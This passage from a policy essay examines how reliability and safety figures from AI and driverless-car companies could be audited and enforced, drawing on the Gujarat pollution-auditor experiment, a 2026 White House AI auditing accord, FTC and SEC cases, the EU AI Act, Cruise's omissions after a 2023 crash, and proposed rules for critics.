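Requiring more of publishers that are larger and hold more of the data could address the objections about cost and access. The table is an untested proposal.

| Publisher | Duties |
|---|---|
| Large developer or operator | All 11 fields, with the event definition, baseline and reporting period registered in advance, and data access for independent researchers |
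| Small developer | All 11 fields for any figure in its advertising, but no duty to register in advance or run extra tests |
| Large organisation that evaluates other companies' products | All 11 fields and advance registration, with "unknown" for data the companies withhold |
| Individual researcher or small campaign group | The same fields without advance registration, and "unknown" where necessary |
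| Anyone who repeats a figure | What it counts, who produced it and the date of the data |

Small operators of driverless cars should still have to report their mileage, because their cars record it automatically. Large critics should register their tests for the same reason developers should. The EBU, for instance, had 22 broadcasters helping with its study of AI assistants, and could have registered its definition of a significant issue before the broadcasters' journalists graded any answers.

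Regulators would have to decide what counts as "large". The number of people a system could harm may be a better threshold than revenue, since a company with few sales can still run a risky service. When the standard applies to critics, it makes more sense to set the threshold by their budget, because that limits how much testing and paperwork they can do.

The record should also distinguish "unknown" from "withheld". A company with bad results can gain from silence if outsiders think it may have no results. If it had to write "withheld", customers would know that the figure existed and could treat its absence as a warning. A company could still write "unknown" when it knew the figure, but that would be a false statement instead of an omission.

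## Who checks the figures, and what happens when they mislead

A rule against false entries is useful only if someone checks the entries. Companies often choose and pay the people who check their figures, which gives the checkers a reason to be lenient. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, often less than proper sampling would have cost, so some auditors probably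 reported measurements they had never taken.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants and made four changes for them.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
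2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings were furthest from the backchecks got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

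Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often just below it. The changes cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

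Backchecks can deter cheating even when they cover only a fifth of the work. If each reading has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one checked.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors may have done better work simply because they earned nearly twice as much. The researchers think the changes depended on each other. Without backchecks, for example, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe from the plant. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

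### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the part that applies most easily to AI, because a developer that hires its own evaluator can also look for a lenient one. No one seems to have run a similar experiment for AI, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

Backchecks would be harder to arrange for chatbots than for pollution audits. Pollution auditors measure the same chemicals at the same outlets, using standard procedures, whereas two evaluators of a chatbot could honestly reach different error rates because they asked different questions or defined an error differently. The first evaluator would have to keep the questions, answers and grading rules, and the developer would have to keep the exact model version available. A second evaluator could then regrade a random sample of the answers. Evaluators' pay should not depend on perfect agreement, because even careful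 lawyers in the Stanford study of legal research tools disagreed on about one label in seven.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced models, each will keep auditing the same few developers and may hope to sell them other services.

Central payment looks more practical. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and a public body could use it to hire evaluators at a fixed fee. But an honest report changes a company's behaviour only if someone acts on it. The plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could fine them or cut off their electricity.

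### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump in which they promised to bring in outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

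The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company must form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

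The arrangement has more in common with Gujarat's old system than with the new one.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The AI company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The AI company, if it pays the auditor it hires |
| Who rechecks the work | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Independent engineers | Nobody announced so far |
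| Penalty for the audited company | Fines or closure | Fines or closure | None |

PYMNTS (2026) titled its article *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* because the accord has no penalties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

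Some auditors also want stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only a few of them, and then issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so tighter qualifications could bring it business. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. This auditor also has an interest in the outcome, but evidence from Gujarat supports the argument, because audits there sold for less than it cost to do one honestly.

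Under the accord, the auditor examines a company's controls against dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that break into other systems. A company could therefore pass even a strict audit while advertising a misleading hallucination rate. The simplest fix would be to require the auditor, by contract, to trace every reliability figure in the company's advertising and investor presentations back to the original records.

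### What independent evaluators can see

Evaluators who take no fee still depend on developers for access. METR, the group that popularised time horizons, says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, a condition METR disclosed.

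Most outsiders have limited access to the products they evaluate. The Stanford researchers could test legal research tools only as customers, and the vendors in Vals AI's tests could withdraw before publication. An evaluator with an ordinary account can measure how often a product fails on chosen questions, but can't see what customers ask, what they complain about or how many internal tests the company ran.

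Government bodies can demand more, but they don't always share what they learn. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the Trump administration had not published its own framework for AI models as of October. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports another limit, which is that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them.

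### Advertising law

US advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, a duty called substantiation. The FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by considering the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of testing it and what experts in the field would expect. If a company refers to a particular kind of evidence in an advertisement, for example by writing "tests show", it must have at least that evidence.

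The burden of having good evidence falls on the company, which holds the records. The FTC can bring a case because a company lacked that evidence, without first measuring the product's true error rate. It can also act against a true statement that misleads by leaving out something that would matter to customers.

The law prohibits deceptive advertising, but the penalties are weak. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away its quickest way to obtain refunds for customers. Workado paid nothing over its 98% accuracy claim, and its settlement became final about 14 months after the advertisements ended. A company that expects to sell for a year or two before being ordered to stop might decide the risk is worth taking.

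States can sometimes do more. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before the sales suspension took effect. In February 2026 it said that Tesla had done so, and it dropped the suspension.

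Tesla seems to have changed its wording because it risked losing sales in its largest US market. But the case was about names, and three months later Tesla still claimed on its website that FSD was seven times safer. To judge that claim, the DMV would have had to examine the difference between airbag crashes and tow-away crashes, which is much harder to explain to a court than a misleading name.

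Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued it in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

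These allegations are unproven, and a claim that a product is "safe" is harder to test than a numerical one. The conversations in the complaints could show that ChatGPT sometimes causes serious harm, but not how often. The states may not need a rate if they can prove that OpenAI knew about a serious danger and hid it from parents. But if OpenAI defends itself with a low rate of harm, the court will need to know how the company counted harmful conversations and whether it looked for ones that nobody reported.

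### Investors and the European Union

US securities law covers what companies tell investors. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which sold a drive-through ordering system. Presto had claimed the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but most orders required human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's poor finances.

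In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of falsely telling investors that its AI completed purchases without human help except in unusual cases. Prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand. Nate had raised more than $40 million.

The alleged falsehoods in these cases were simple, but a figure that is accurate and selectively chosen is harder to attack. Investors who sue for fraud must usually prove that a statement was materially misleading and that the speaker knew this or was reckless. A company that publishes its method can reply that investors had the chance to read it. US law also protects many forecasts that come with suitable warnings, so claiming that a system "is" ten times safer carries more legal risk than predicting that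 it "will be".

The European Union's AI Act instead requires some developers to publish accuracy figures. Under Article 15, providers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems for screening job applicants, must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect this accuracy. A seller in Workado's position would have trouble meeting that requirement. For a large company, the fine for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

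The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also won't cover many of the claims that matter most to the public, because general-purpose chatbots are not automatically high-risk and cars are mostly subject to separate rules. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a particular measure, so until technical standards do, a provider can choose a flattering one.

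### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise told reporters that its car had braked hard to reduce the impact, and the video it showed them ended before the dragging. The next day its staff met several regulators. According to a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, staff knew about the dragging but planned to play the full video without explaining it. A poor internet connection probably stopped some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The California DMV said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop and learned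 about the rest from another agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the DMV the whole video.

Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. The penalties came over the next 13 months.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and extra reporting duties |
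| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000, with an admission that Cruise had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a tiny amount compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days, its chief executive resigned the next month, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. General Motors cited cost and competition, so the crash wasn't the only cause.

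Leaving out the dragging wouldn't have changed Cruise's crash rate, since the collision counted as one crash either way. But it hid the most important safety failure, which was that the car moved with a person underneath it. Regulators can miss this kind of omission if they check only whether a company has counted every crash, so they also need video and vehicle data for serious crashes.

Quinn Emanuel's review criticised Cruise's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise made its admission to the Justice Department. This shows why regulators shouldn't rely on an investigation paid for by the company under investigation, although it doesn't prove that Cruise's payment influenced the law firm.

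### Why critics face fewer rules

A company that advertises "98% accurate" needs evidence before it makes the claim. Critics have no general duty to substantiate what they say, so a campaigner or journalist can write "fails half the time" without any evidence. The US constitution strongly protects public debate but does not protect misleading advertising.

A company can sue a critic for defamation, but it must show that the critic made a false statement of fact. If the company counts as a public figure, it must also show that the critic knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. In 1984 the loudspeaker maker Bose lost such a case in the Supreme Court. Consumer Reports had written that the sound of instruments from a Bose speaker wandered "about the room", but its tester had heard the sound move along the wall. The Court found that the inaccurate wording was not a deliberate or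 reckless falsehood. A critic who honestly misunderstands a crash rate would have a similar defence.

Critics come under stricter rules when they sell something. A vendor of error-detection software that advertises a high failure rate for chatbots needs evidence for that rate, and a rival can sue the vendor for false advertising. Short sellers can face fraud charges if they lie to push down a share price. Journals can correct or retract papers, and press bodies such as Britain's Independent Press Standards Organisation can order member newspapers to publish corrections. But none of these checks applies to an unpaid blogger, or to a politician who repeats an old figure.

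There are good reasons for most of this difference. Sellers profit directly when customers believe their claims. They also hold most of the records, so if critics were legally required to substantiate every criticism, a company could silence them by withholding data.

The dispute between X, Elon Musk's social network, and the campaign group Media Matters shows the danger of taking such disagreements to court. In November 2023 Media Matters published screenshots of major companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. X sued, arguing that the group had manipulated its feed to produce these pairings, which made up fewer than 50 of 5.5 billion ad views that day. X had a fair point about exposure if readers took the screenshots as typical. But the lawsuit was expensive for Media Matters, which laid off staff in 2024. The FTC then opened an investigation of the group, and in August 2025 a federal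 judge temporarily blocked the agency's demand for documents, finding that it was probably retaliatory. X could have corrected the impression by publishing its figures instead of suing.

### Rules that critics could accept

Disclosing interests is the easiest remedy, since it takes a critic only a sentence, and it shouldn't disqualify anyone. In 2020 the short seller Hindenburg Research disclosed that it would profit if shares in the truck maker Nikola fell, and correctly reported that Nikola had filmed a truck rolling down a hill as if it were driving under its own power. Disclosure gives readers a reason to check a figure, but they still have to check it.

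Data access could come with conditions. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A similar rule for AI reliability data would give critics the exposure figures they lack. Critics who refused the conditions could still criticise from outside. A public body should approve the researchers, because a company would be tempted to approve only friendly ones.

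Public corrections matter most for figures that spread widely. A critic who learns that a number is wrong or out of date should correct it on the page where it first appeared, date the correction, and tell the organisations known to have repeated it. Losing access to company data would be a reasonable penalty for an approved researcher who refused. Editors and readers would have to put pressure on everyone else, but editors may not always be reliable, since some medical journals published only 23 of 58 correction letters.

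Joint tests require more of both sides, but they could settle disputes that corrections can't. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted "adversarial collaboration", in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. In 2023 they reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. They found that as income rises, happiness levels off among the least happy people but keeps rising for most others.

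Thomson Reuters and the Stanford researchers disagreed about which questions were typical for the company's legal research tool. To test it, a third party could have drawn 500 questions at random from customers' searches, after removing confidential details. The two sides would have needed to agree beforehand on what counted as a hallucination, or to report the rate under each definition. With 500 questions, an observed error rate of 20% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 24%, precise enough to distinguish the company's estimate of roughly 10% from the study's 33%.

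A company can still refuse to take part, or delay until the product is obsolete. The terms should therefore include a deadline and a promise to publish the result, whatever it is, and critics should remain free to run their own test if the company declines. The two sides would also have to agree on who pays the graders. The evidence from Gujarat suggests putting the money in a central fund and having someone else choose the graders.
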